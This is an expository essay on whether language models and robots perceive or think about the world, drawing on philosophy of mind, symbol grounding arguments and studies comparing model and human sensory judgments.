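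The model represents the number of characters in a line with overlapping internal features. One is active when the line has reached roughly 35 to 55 characters, another between 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises, much as animals' sense of number gets less precise for larger numbers. To test whether the model uses the count, the researchers took a line of 42 characters and replaced the model's representation of its length with those of other lengths. The model's predictions of line breaks changed accordingly.

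Few readers could sense that a line had reached 42 characters. The model's estimate is also inexact, and classifiers that read it from an early layer were typically off by about five characters. The model can also make errors that seem strange to a person. In files that record changes to computer code, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. When the researchers put "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the model often failed to predict the line break, apparently because part of its counting mechanism now started from the "@@". Most other pairs of characters had a much weaker effect. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to an optical illusion, in which a habit that usually helps people judge size misleads them, but they don't claim that the two work alike.

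### The case for a difference in kind

Bats and people also differ in what they can sense and how sensitive they are to it, so such differences alone don't make a machine's access to data different in kind from human perception. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue for a deeper difference. They divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that people and language models diverge at each, starting with perception. In their account, a person begins in a situation, among objects, voices and faces, and their brain picks out things, people and possible actions before they start to think about it. A language model begins with a string of characters, which the tokenizer splits without regard to what the text is about. They extend the argument to models that take in images, sound or video, calling these models'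 access "fundamentally derivative" because they receive ready-made embeddings and don't explore anything with a body.

AI systems often learn from data that people have already selected. A photograph of a lemon exists because someone thought the lemon worth photographing, chose an angle and perhaps wrote a caption. Lemons that nobody photographs or mentions do not appear in the training data. Zhang (2024), in *Sora and V-JEPA Have Not Learned The Complete Real World Model*, points out that video clips, like human perception, show the world in fragments, but editors have more freedom to join scenes from different viewpoints. A person, however, can usually choose what to perceive next.

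Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens". They say a language model may treat this as a neutral remark, whereas a person would hear the threat in the speaker's voice. But this compares someone in the room with a model that has only a transcript. A person reading the same transcript would also have to guess at the tone, and a model that takes in sound could receive the voice. The example shows how much is left out when people give a model only a transcript.

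Their point about exploration is harder to answer, and O'Regan and Noë offer a theory that would explain why exploration matters. They hold that seeing is a skill, which consists in a practical grasp of how sensations change with movement. They call these patterns of change sensorimotor contingencies. A lemon looks bigger as someone walks towards it, its hidden side comes into view as they walk round it, and it vanishes when they blink. Blinking has no effect on sounds, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

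O'Regan and Noë think these rules make seeing different from hearing or touching, because nothing in a nerve signal itself marks it as coming from the eye or the skin. They compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The lights and dials on the control panel no longer make sense, but the engineers can work out which lights belong to the cameras and which to the robot arms by pressing buttons and watching what changes. They could not do this from a recording of the lights unless it also showed which buttons someone had pressed.

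Noë (2006) writes in *Précis of Action in Perception* that perception is "something we do". His model of perception is a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered space. If this is right, a language model that receives a sentence about a lemon does not perceive the lemon at all, and giving it a single photograph would not change that.

Whether recordings could give a machine what humans get from perception depends on the role of action in perceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) distinguishes two possibilities. Action may be only a means of getting new input, as when someone walks round a table to see the other side. In that case, enough recordings from enough angles could replace the walking. Or action, or at least the capacity for it, may be part of perceiving, and then no recording could replace it.

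The boldest version of the second view holds that perceiving is bodily action. Aizawa (2019), in *Is perceiving bodily action?*, argues that research on paralysed people strongly challenges this claim, and that its supporters have not fully appreciated the challenge. If someone can see without moving, movement at that moment can't be necessary for seeing.

A weaker version can survive this objection. O'Regan and Noë borrow the scientist Donald MacKay's example of a person holding a bottle without moving their hand. The skin soon registers very little, yet the person still feels a bottle, because their brain is ready for how the sensations would change if the hand slid up to the neck or down to the label. A paralysed person might keep that kind of readiness. But then a machine might also acquire some of it without moving. Sminchisescu (2026) points out in *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*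 that video already contains the consequences of actions, and that a system can learn much about the structure of the world by observing them.

The last part of the argument is that nothing is at stake for the machine. Hunger, fear and plans direct people's attention, and people feel the consequences of their mistakes, as when someone bites into a lemon expecting an orange. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a language model's errors have no such consequences for it, and that rewarding some of its answers in training adjusts its tendencies without giving it goals of its own. Having something at stake may well matter for judgment, but it is less obvious that perception requires it, because a person can see a lemon on a stranger's table without wanting or fearing anything. Needs have probably shaped what human eyes are good at seeing, but not every act of seeing has to depend on a need.

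### How direct is human perception?

One reply to this case is that people don't have direct access to lemons either, because their brains receive nerve signals and have to infer what caused them. The nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz held that perceptions are signs of things, and that people learn to read these signs. Part of his evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, came from people whose eyes can't move. When they try to look to one side, the whole scene seems to jump that way. The brain expects the image on the retina to shift when it sends the eye muscles a command to move, so if the image stays put, the brain treats this as a sign that the world has moved.

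Receiving only numbers doesn't rule out perception in a machine, because human nerve impulses don't resemble a lemon any more than numbers do. But Helmholtz also held that people learn what their sensations signify by acting and seeing whether the new sensations are the ones they expected. His view makes human perception indirect but ties it to action. Text is less direct than the signals from an eye, because another person has already decided what to mention.

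A second reply is that text itself is something a model senses. Gurnee and colleagues call tokens the model's only "sensory" input, and suggest thinking of its early layers as perceiving the text. Their findings give this some support, since the model extracts a quantity that its input doesn't state and uses it to guide what it does next. However, the model senses only text in this way. It may register that a line about lemons is nearly full without registering anything about a lemon. Whether it can still think about lemons, through its connection to the people who wrote the line, is a separate question about what gives words their meaning.

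### Agents with cameras and tools

The third reply is that many AI systems no longer just receive data. They work as agents, which choose actions, observe the results and choose again. Sminchisescu distinguishes passive perception, in which a system works with whatever observations it gets, from active perception, in which it also decides what to observe next, for example by moving a camera or picking something up.

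Some agents are active only in a limited sense. *ResVision* deals with models that can enlarge part of an image before answering. This resembles leaning in for a closer look, but each new view shows only what the original file already contained, so enlarging a photograph of a lemon cannot reveal the back of the lemon.

The enlarged piece also lacks information about its position in the scene, because the model numbers its patches from zero again. In tests with various degrees of enlargement, a model located the piece in the original image only 40% to 48% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% with a method that used a sharper full image and sent it again with each enlarged piece, with the piece's position marked. People seldom have this problem when they move their eyes, because the brain keeps track of its commands to the eyes.

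A robot with a camera and a gripper can get new evidence by driving round the table and turning the lemon over, then correct its estimate of the lemon's size. Sminchisescu cites Gemini Robotics, a Google DeepMind system that connects vision and language to planning and movement, as an example of a system that may keep updating its picture of the situation and change its plans as it acts.

O'Regan and Noë allow that a machine could have visual awareness. One of their examples is a missile guidance system that tracks an aircraft. If the missile turns left, the image of the aircraft shifts to the right, and the system has to compensate. They describe it as having mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking aircraft. Visual awareness, in their view, also requires the perceiver to use this mastery in thought and planning, and they say the same would apply to a machine. Their theory counts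 heavily against a text-only model, but a robot that explores a lemon and uses what it finds to plan could meet its conditions.

Several differences would remain. A robot that runs on a language model learned most of what it knows about lemons from people's records before it encountered one, whereas a child handles things long before learning to read about them. A robot may also learn less from each encounter. Sminchisescu distinguishes updating an estimate during a task from deeper learning, in which the results of actions change the system's lasting memory and how it represents the world, and calls the deeper kind comparatively underdeveloped. A camera and a gripper also don't give a robot taste, smell or thirst, and its purposes come from whoever built it or gave it the task.

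Engineers could narrow some of these gaps with better sensors and learning methods, but the gap in purposes is harder to judge. O'Regan and Noë say that mastery makes sense only in relation to a system's purpose. The missile in their example got its purpose from engineers, so they apparently don't require a system's purpose to be its own. Someone who thinks that perceiving requires needs of one's own would still see a difference in kind between the robot and a person. For everyone else, the sharp difference is between systems that can explore the things they represent and systems that can't, and some machines can now explore them, as people can.

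### Bats, dogs and language models

People perceive only part of what is around them. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the German word *Umwelt*, meaning "surroundings", for the world as a kind of animal perceives it. Sminchisescu explains that an animal's Umwelt depends on its senses, its body, its way of life and the things it can do. A bat, a dog, a person and a self-driving car could be in the same street but perceive different worlds. A dog might respond mainly to a lemon's smell, while a person notices the colour and thinks of lemonade.

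On Uexküll's view, human perception is one of many selections from the physical world, so a machine with a different selection is not necessarily cut off from the world. A robot's selection, or Umwelt, might include exact distances that people can only estimate. A text-only model's might consist of tokens, with line lengths standing out and lemons present only as something written about. But Uexküll's idea was about living things, for which food, danger and mates matter. A text-only model has inputs and outputs but no obvious needs, so the term fits it only loosely.

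Bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and sensing the echoes. In 1974, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that someone could learn every physical fact about this and still not know what it is like for the bat. He added that imagining hanging upside down and catching insects in one's mouth shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.

Nagel assumed that bats have experiences, which nobody can assume of a language model. His argument gives a reason to doubt that people could imagine a machine's point of view if it had one, but the strangeness of the machine's input is no evidence that it does. The argument also gives a reason to doubt that a machine could imagine human experience, since a complete description of what lemons taste like to people might still leave out the taste.

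### Patterns that nobody has noticed

If machines can pick up things that people can't, they might also discover things that people never could. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher predicted that AI will detect "aspects of reality humans have not detected", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Thinking, As We Know It, May Cease to Exist*.

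Machines can reveal things that people have not detected, which is not very surprising. Telescopes and X-ray machines have long done this, and computer analysis finds patterns in data that nobody had noticed. A bolder claim is that AI could reach a reality closed to human minds. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, gave the best-known account of such a reality.

Kant distinguished things as they appear to people from things as they are in themselves. He thought that the mind uses space, time and basic concepts such as cause to order what the senses deliver, so everything people can experience already has this order. Zhang stresses Kant's argument that, because people take in the world in scattered pieces, one after another, the mind must join them into a coherent whole. Someone who walks round a table with a lemon on it sees the lemon from a series of angles but experiences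 a single object. According to Kant, people cannot know what the lemon is like apart from this ordering.

Engelsberg Ideas' *What Kant and Spinoza can teach us about AI* applies this distinction to AI by treating raw data as the thing in itself and the model's internal representations as the filter that makes it intelligible. This puts the boundary in the wrong place. Before a model receives an image, a camera has recorded it at a particular place and time by responding to light from an object. Such data belong among Kant's appearances, along with the lemon on the table. Kant thought people could know of a magnetic matter from the way iron filings move, and he did not count it as a thing in itself merely because human senses are too coarse to perceive it directly.

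Suppose an AI system finds a faint pattern in infrared images of lemons that predicts which ones will rot within a week. Human eyes can't see infrared light, and nobody had noticed the pattern. But it is still a pattern in space and time, with causes and effects, and anyone can check the prediction by waiting a week. The discovery adds to what people know about how lemons appear to instruments, but not to what they know about lemons as they are in themselves.

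A machine might conceivably order its input in some way other than space and time. In Kant's scheme, it would then have different appearances from ours but still couldn't know things in themselves. Many philosophers reject Kant's distinction between the two, but that doesn't support the claim that AI could go beyond appearances either. Without the distinction, no part of reality is closed to humans, and AI could only find facts that people haven't discovered yet.

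Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher make a better argument, which is about explanation. In an essay quoted in Berkowitz's *The New Human-Machine World* (2023), they write that highly complex AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding", because it solves riddles by processes that remain unknown. A fruit seller could rely on the infrared pattern for years without anyone knowing why it works. But this would be a gap in people's explanations, which a biologist might fill by finding, say, a mould that slightly warms the peel.

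## Can a system that has never sensed anything think about the world?

A language model trained only on text may not perceive lemons at all, but it might still think about them. Philosophers have disagreed since ancient times about whether thought needs the senses. Aristotle wrote that the soul never thinks without an image, while Plato held that people could think before they had senses or a body. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, puts a common modern argument against language models like this:

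1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Much of the support for this kind of argument comes from thought experiments about someone who handles symbols without knowing what they mean.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Readers can tell without being told that he didn't eat it. The programs could also answer questions about such unstated details, because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

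Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he passes back whichever symbols the rules prescribe. Unknown to him, he is receiving a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. His argument is roughly this:

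1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. Searle could do the same in Chinese without understanding any Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he is arguing against functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal roles rather than by what they are made of.

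The systems reply is an objection to the step from the second line to the third. It holds that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, so if he didn't understand Chinese, it couldn't either. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a heavy lorry can have light parts. Searle also objects that the only reason to believe in a Chinese-understanding system inside him is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. He is right about that, but his own failure to understand Chinese doesn't settle the question either.

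The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle thinks this concedes that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols, because it adds causal relations with the world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still only follows rules. As before, the weak step is inferring that the robot doesn't understand because Searle doesn't. People can see even though no single nerve cell in the brain knows that its signals come from the eye.

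### A dictionary entirely in Chinese

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asks how symbols inside a system could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more characters, which lead to others. An adult might eventually work it out, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way. His argument has two premises:

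1. Symbols can't get meaning of their own just from their links to other symbols.
2. In a purely symbolic system, symbols have links only to other symbols.
3. So the symbols in such a system have no meaning of their own.

Harnad's solution is to connect some of the symbols to the senses. Someone who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, and learns which features distinguish them from animals such as donkeys. The word "horse" then names whatever has those features. If "stripes" is also connected to the senses, a person who has never seen a zebra can learn that it is a horse with stripes and then recognise one at first sight. Like Barsalou's theory of perceptual symbols, Harnad's solution gives the senses a basic role in meaning, but only elementary words need to be connected to the senses directly.

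Harnad was criticising systems that follow explicit rules, and he proposed neural networks as a way of learning the features. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models face a similar problem even though they are neural networks. The models' embeddings reflect which words occur near which others, so the models seem to relate numbers only to other numbers, as rule-based systems relate symbols only to other symbols.

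Both premises can be disputed. Some philosophers think that links between symbols can give them meaning. Others would say that a language model's words are linked to the world through the people who first wrote them.

### An octopus on the line

The linguists Emily Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form, meaning the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning itself. They define meaning as a relation

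M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. The relation contains pairs (e, i) in which someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i, such as "Open the window!" and the wish to have a window opened. Understanding is getting from e to i.

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two English speakers live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict what one islander, B, will reply to the other, A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

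Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only fall back on B's replies to similar messages, so it answers, "Cool idea, great job!" Later a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are. The argument runs:

1. Meaning connects expressions to intents about things outside language.
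2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to learn the connection.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, an early language model, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière note that by 2023 models often gave plausible answers to such questions, so the prediction that the octopus would give itself away now looks wrong. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies, but a general rule can cover cases that nobody has listed, as the formula for falling objects does.

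In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the islanders might never discover the octopus. Its messages still seem to have no meaning of their own, and good replies can't refute that intuition.

The third premise is harder to assess. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on the code-sharing website GitHub, without showing it what any program does. They say it would be absurd to expect this model to run a program correctly. But the shared code includes tests that state which output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They don't show that a model couldn't learn to do so by itself. Ordinary text has similar clues, as when a character in a novel says "Open the window!" and another opens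 it. A sceptic can reply that the model has only words for the opening of the window, too.

The second premise no longer describes most systems in use. Bender and Koller's argument is about models trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn meaning from additional data to the extent that those data represent people's intents. Developers now train models further on human feedback and often on images.

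Bender and Koller also point to children, who learn language by attending to things together with other people. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. This is good evidence about how children learn, but a machine might learn differently.

### Pure thinkers

Chalmers replies to the argument at the start of this section mainly by rejecting its second premise. That premise is based on what he calls the sense-thought thesis, which says that, necessarily, anyone who thinks a thought was able to sense at that time or earlier. The words "or earlier" allow for people who have lost the ability to sense.

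He counts something as sensing if it involves input from the outside world, sensory experience, or a representation that resembles what it stands for, as a picture does. This broad definition makes the thesis easier to defend, so refuting the thesis is a stronger result.

The thesis that thinking requires the senses covers all possible thinkers, not just people. Chalmers thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses, including those of the body, would never develop the ability to think. But this may only be a fact about how humans develop. Even Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that humans need the senses to think, allowed that angels could think without them.

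A single possible exception would refute the thesis. Chalmers proposes a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something close to one, a man created fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought this man would still affirm his own existence. But the floating man has senses that he isn't using, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs at all. It thinks only about arithmetic, starting with simple sums and eventually proving that the prime numbers never run out. Chalmers then argues:

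1. A pure thinker is conceivable, at least at first sight.
2. Whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. There is no such reason.
4. So pure thinkers are possible, and the sense-thought thesis is false.

The most important objection is that thinking may have a hidden essence. Water turned out to be H₂O, so a liquid with a different chemistry isn't water, however similar it seems. Researchers might likewise discover that human thinking always involves some process that requires the senses. A being without this process would then be doing only something similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He doubts that the concept of thinking is so closely tied to humans, and says that an AI system that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks.

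Several theories might supply such an essence, but Chalmers argues that each is plausible only in a weak form, about some thoughts:

- **Strong concept empiricism** holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Even if it were true of people, it would say little about other thinkers, and Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory format.
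- **Strong externalism** holds that every thought depends partly on relations to the thinker's environment. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge made a good case that some thoughts do. For example, thinking about water seems to require some connection to water. It doesn't follow that thinking that two and two make four requires a connection to anything outside the thinker.
- **Strong embodiment** holds that every thought consists partly of bodily processes, or in a related version, of movement. Arithmetic may require mental action, such as working through a proof, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that it requires a body that can move.

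Chalmers calls these arguments "far from conclusive", and we may still discover an unknown essence of thought. A critic such as Harnad could also ask what makes the imagined system's states thoughts about the number two. Chalmers answers that such concepts get their content largely from their role in the thinker's reasoning, so his case against the sense-thought thesis depends on that account of meaning.

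He also accepts large limits on what a pure thinker could think. It could think about logic, mathematics, causes and itself. It could wonder whether something outside it causes its thoughts, and propose scientific laws that concern only how certain quantities depend on one another. But it could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or what it is to dance. Its concept of space might be purely mathematical. It could not look at an object and think "that", and it probably could not think about Barack Obama except as whoever fits a certain description.

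A language model is less isolated than a being that only thinks, because it receives and produces text. Chalmers compares it to a "pure thinker/talker", which also understands and uses language. Such a being could learn from others that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, and so think about Obama himself. Chalmers claims only that a lack of senses wouldn't prevent language models from thinking, not that they can think. The lack of senses should matter least in mathematics, where AI systems have had some of their greatest successes.

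### What Mary learns

Words are a poorer substitute for the senses when the subject is colour. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like.

Chalmers thinks that pure thinker/talkers, and language models if they can think, would be like Mary before she leaves her room. They could use the word "red" knowledgeably, relying partly on other speakers, but would lack the full concept that comes with seeing red. The blind participants who explained why objects have the colours they do may be in a similar position, although no real person knows as much as Mary.

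What Mary lacks might not affect her answers to any question. Seeing red might make some questions about colour easier for an ordinary person, but Chalmers suggests that a perfect reasoner could have worked out the same answers inside the room, though perhaps more slowly. If so, a language model could pass every written test about colour and still lack part of the human concept of red.

Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns a new fact or only a new way of thinking about facts she already knew. On the second view, a system without senses could in principle know every fact about red, but not in the way people do.

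### Words with a history

Externalism gives a more direct reply to Harnad and the octopus. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, externalists think that what words are about depends on something outside the speaker's mind. In Saul Kripke's account, parents name a baby, and the name passes along a chain of speakers. Someone at the far end can use it to refer to that person without knowing much about them.

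Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical makeup, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Burge added that people often depend on their community for what their words mean, even when they only partly understand them.

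*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) describes and criticises a paper in which Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply these ideas to language models. Their example is Luke, who reads a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The claim is false and Luke knows nothing else about Peano, but when he repeats it, he still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model might also refer to Peano, because the strings it receives have histories that lead back to things in the world. The octopus similarly got the word "coconut" from people who had handled coconuts.

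Ostertag objects that, on Kripke's view, people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Ostertag accepts that models could refer to things if they had such intentions, or if, as some philosophers think, reference doesn't require them.

He also objects that history can't explain why "water" refers to water and not to oxygen. Every sample of water people have talked about also contained oxygen, so both are equally part of the word's history. Deferring to chemists doesn't solve this, because what they count as water depends on what they are doing. They need purer water for a sensitive experiment than for a warm bath.

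The problem with oxygen is serious for any theory in which a word's history alone settles its meaning, but it applies to people's words as much as to a machine's. People must have something else that settles what they mean, and a model might have it too.

Some researchers also reject the externalist approach. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy describe their response to Mandelkern and Linzen as "internalist".

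### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, not from direct reference to the world (summarised in Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025, *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*). For example, part of understanding "larger" is being able to infer that if a melon is larger than a lemon, and the lemon is larger than a grape, then the melon is larger than the grape. Language models learn many such relations from text, so this view offers a way to reject Harnad's first premise.

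The Twin Earth thought experiment shows a limit of this account. The word "water" could play the same role in reasoning on Earth and Twin Earth but refer to different liquids, so the role alone can't fix what the word refers to. Chalmers says that Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference, but he thinks a pure thinker's thoughts, which also get their content from their role in reasoning, could be true or false of the world.

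A word's history and its role in inference might together determine what it refers to better than either would alone. The history of the word "water" can rule out XYZ. Its role might rule out oxygen, because people infer that water will fill a glass or freeze in winter, but don't infer this about oxygen. Language models could have both the history and the role, at least in part, but having both would not give them the experience Mary lacks.

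### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people have confused several things called grounding. They distinguish five:

- **Referential grounding** connects a representation to the thing it represents, as "Paris" refers to Paris.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects it to representations of sensing and movement, such as the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick for "football".
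- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words or concepts, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried".
- **Communicative grounding** is what people do in conversation to make sure they mean the same thing.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects words to stored information, for example in a database.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding can explain how a language model's lists of numbers could be about anything outside the model. It criticises Harnad's solution for connecting words to sensory representations without explaining what those represent. Harnad thinks sensory representations of horses are about horses because horses cause them. But a donkey in fog might cause the same representation, and a theory of meaning has to explain why this would be a mistake rather than a correct representation of a donkey in fog.

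One way to answer this question is to ask what a representation is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some models gain the connection to the world that representation requires when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer true answers, training strengthens internal states partly because they help the model describe the world accurately. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, and count as mistaken when they fail to do so. But raters also reward answers that merely sound right, so training may give some states the function of pleasing people.

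*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow for referential grounding without human feedback in limited domains. They do not claim that grounded models understand anything.

### Bypassing the problem

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects and the arrows between them, to compare two ways of answering a question:

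Person: H → C → Pred(W)

Model: H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W)

H is the set of situations a person might be in, including what they know and want to find out. In the first route, the person consults other people's texts (C) and interprets them as claims about possible states of the world (Pred(W)). In the second, the person writes a prompt, which becomes tokens (C′). A trained model from a set G turns the tokens into an output (O), which the person interprets.

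The model's answer is sound if it contains only claims that a well-informed person could have reached by the first route:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here h is the person's situation, and each P is a set of claims. Suppose someone asks what photosynthesis needs, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, and adding "soil" would make it unsound.

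For people, the diagram also has an arrow representing experience, which runs directly from H to W, the world. The model's route has no such arrow, and the user takes the last step, turning the output into a claim about the world. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, not that Paris is the capital. The model relies on connections that people have already made through perception, action and holding one another responsible for what they say.

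The diagram makes this position precise but doesn't prove it, because Floridi and colleagues decided where to draw the arrows. Someone who thinks a model can interpret its own output would draw the last arrow differently. Floridi and colleagues also accept that people can connect "Paris" to Paris through testimony, without going there. They would say that people bring their own senses and responsibilities to what they read. These differences are real, but they don't show that second-hand reference isn't reference, since Luke's use of "Peano" is also second-hand.

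### Adding cameras and bodies

Several of these arguments weaken or fail when a system has sensors, although attaching a camera isn't always enough. Bender and Koller describe a model that trains on text and photographs with nothing to connect the two. Such a model still couldn't say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But their argument doesn't rule out learning meaning from photographs that come with relevant text. Harnad warns against simply plugging sensors into a finished symbol system, but a robot that learned to recognise and describe the things its words refer to could meet his conditions. A robot that learned from its own sensors would also have something like the experience arrow that Floridi and colleagues reserve for people, though it might not be answerable for what it said.

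Searle's argument applies to robots as much as to text-only models, since he can imagine himself inside either. In "The Vector Grounding Problem," Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. A model that matches pictures to captions might only be connecting two kinds of data, while a text-only model with the right training history might refer to things in the world.

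A machine with a camera would still lack what Mary lacked unless it had visual experience. Chalmers finds it puzzling that a multimodal model might have such experience when a text-only model doesn't. Both receive sequences of binary numbers, and a powerful text-only model could process an image file written as text about as well as a multimodal model processes the image. The human brain, by contrast, processes images and language very differently. Chalmers tentatively suggests that a text-only model could have sensory representations, concepts or even experiences when it processes such a file, if models can have them at all. If so, whether a system can sense would depend more on what it can do with the data than on having a camera.

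## How much of the sensory world do language models recover from text?

Researchers can measure how closely a language model's judgments about lemons or grief match people's, whether or not its words refer to those things, by giving it the tasks psychologists use to study human concepts. The results depend heavily on the task. Large models come close to people when rating how pleasant a word is or how strongly it relates to colour. They do worse when rating how strongly it relates to bodily movement, and much worse when the task is to list whatever comes to mind.

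### Three kinds of task

In a rating task, the researcher names a dimension and asks how strongly it applies to a word. For example, participants might rate how much they experience lemons by smell, from 0 to 5.

In a similarity task, participants judge how alike two things are, or pick the odd one out of three. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third thing is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

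In a property-listing task, participants write down what a word brings to mind, and researchers then sort the answers. People tend to find words similar when the words share many properties. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) gives lions and tigers as an example.

Researchers usually compare a model's answers with people's by calculating a correlation, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no such relationship. But comparing one dimension at a time, such as smell, can miss how the dimensions combine. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out that pasta and roses may both score highly for smell, yet people find pasta more similar to noodles than to roses because of how it looks and tastes.

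Representational similarity analysis takes all the dimensions into account at once. Suppose a person and a model give these invented ratings for smell, taste and touch, in that order:

| Word | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 4, 5, 1 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Noodles | 3, 5, 1 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Roses | 4, 1, 4 | 4, 1, 3 |

The dissimilarity of two words is the distance between their ratings. For the person's pasta and roses, it is

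√[(4 − 4)² + (5 − 1)² + (1 − 4)²] = √25 = 5

Doing this for every pair gives a table of dissimilarities:

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Pasta and roses | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Noodles and roses | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns. Xu, Peng and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the numbers. From most to least alike, the person's pairs rank 1, 2, 3 and the model's rank 2, 1, 3. If D is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and n is the number of pairs, the correlation is

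1 − 6ΣD² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 2) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

The model correctly rates noodles and roses as the least alike, but wrongly rates pasta as closer to roses than to noodles. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but a list of 100 words gives 4,950 pairs.

### Colours and tones

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked the older OpenAI models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge the similarity of colours, tones, tastes and other sensations. The models received these only as descriptions, such as a hex code (the six-character code used on web pages) for a colour or a frequency for a tone. Each prompt also included three examples of human ratings.

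The best model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour. The figures were lower for consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and timbre (0.42), the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. The low figure for consonants is partly due to disagreement among people. Two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

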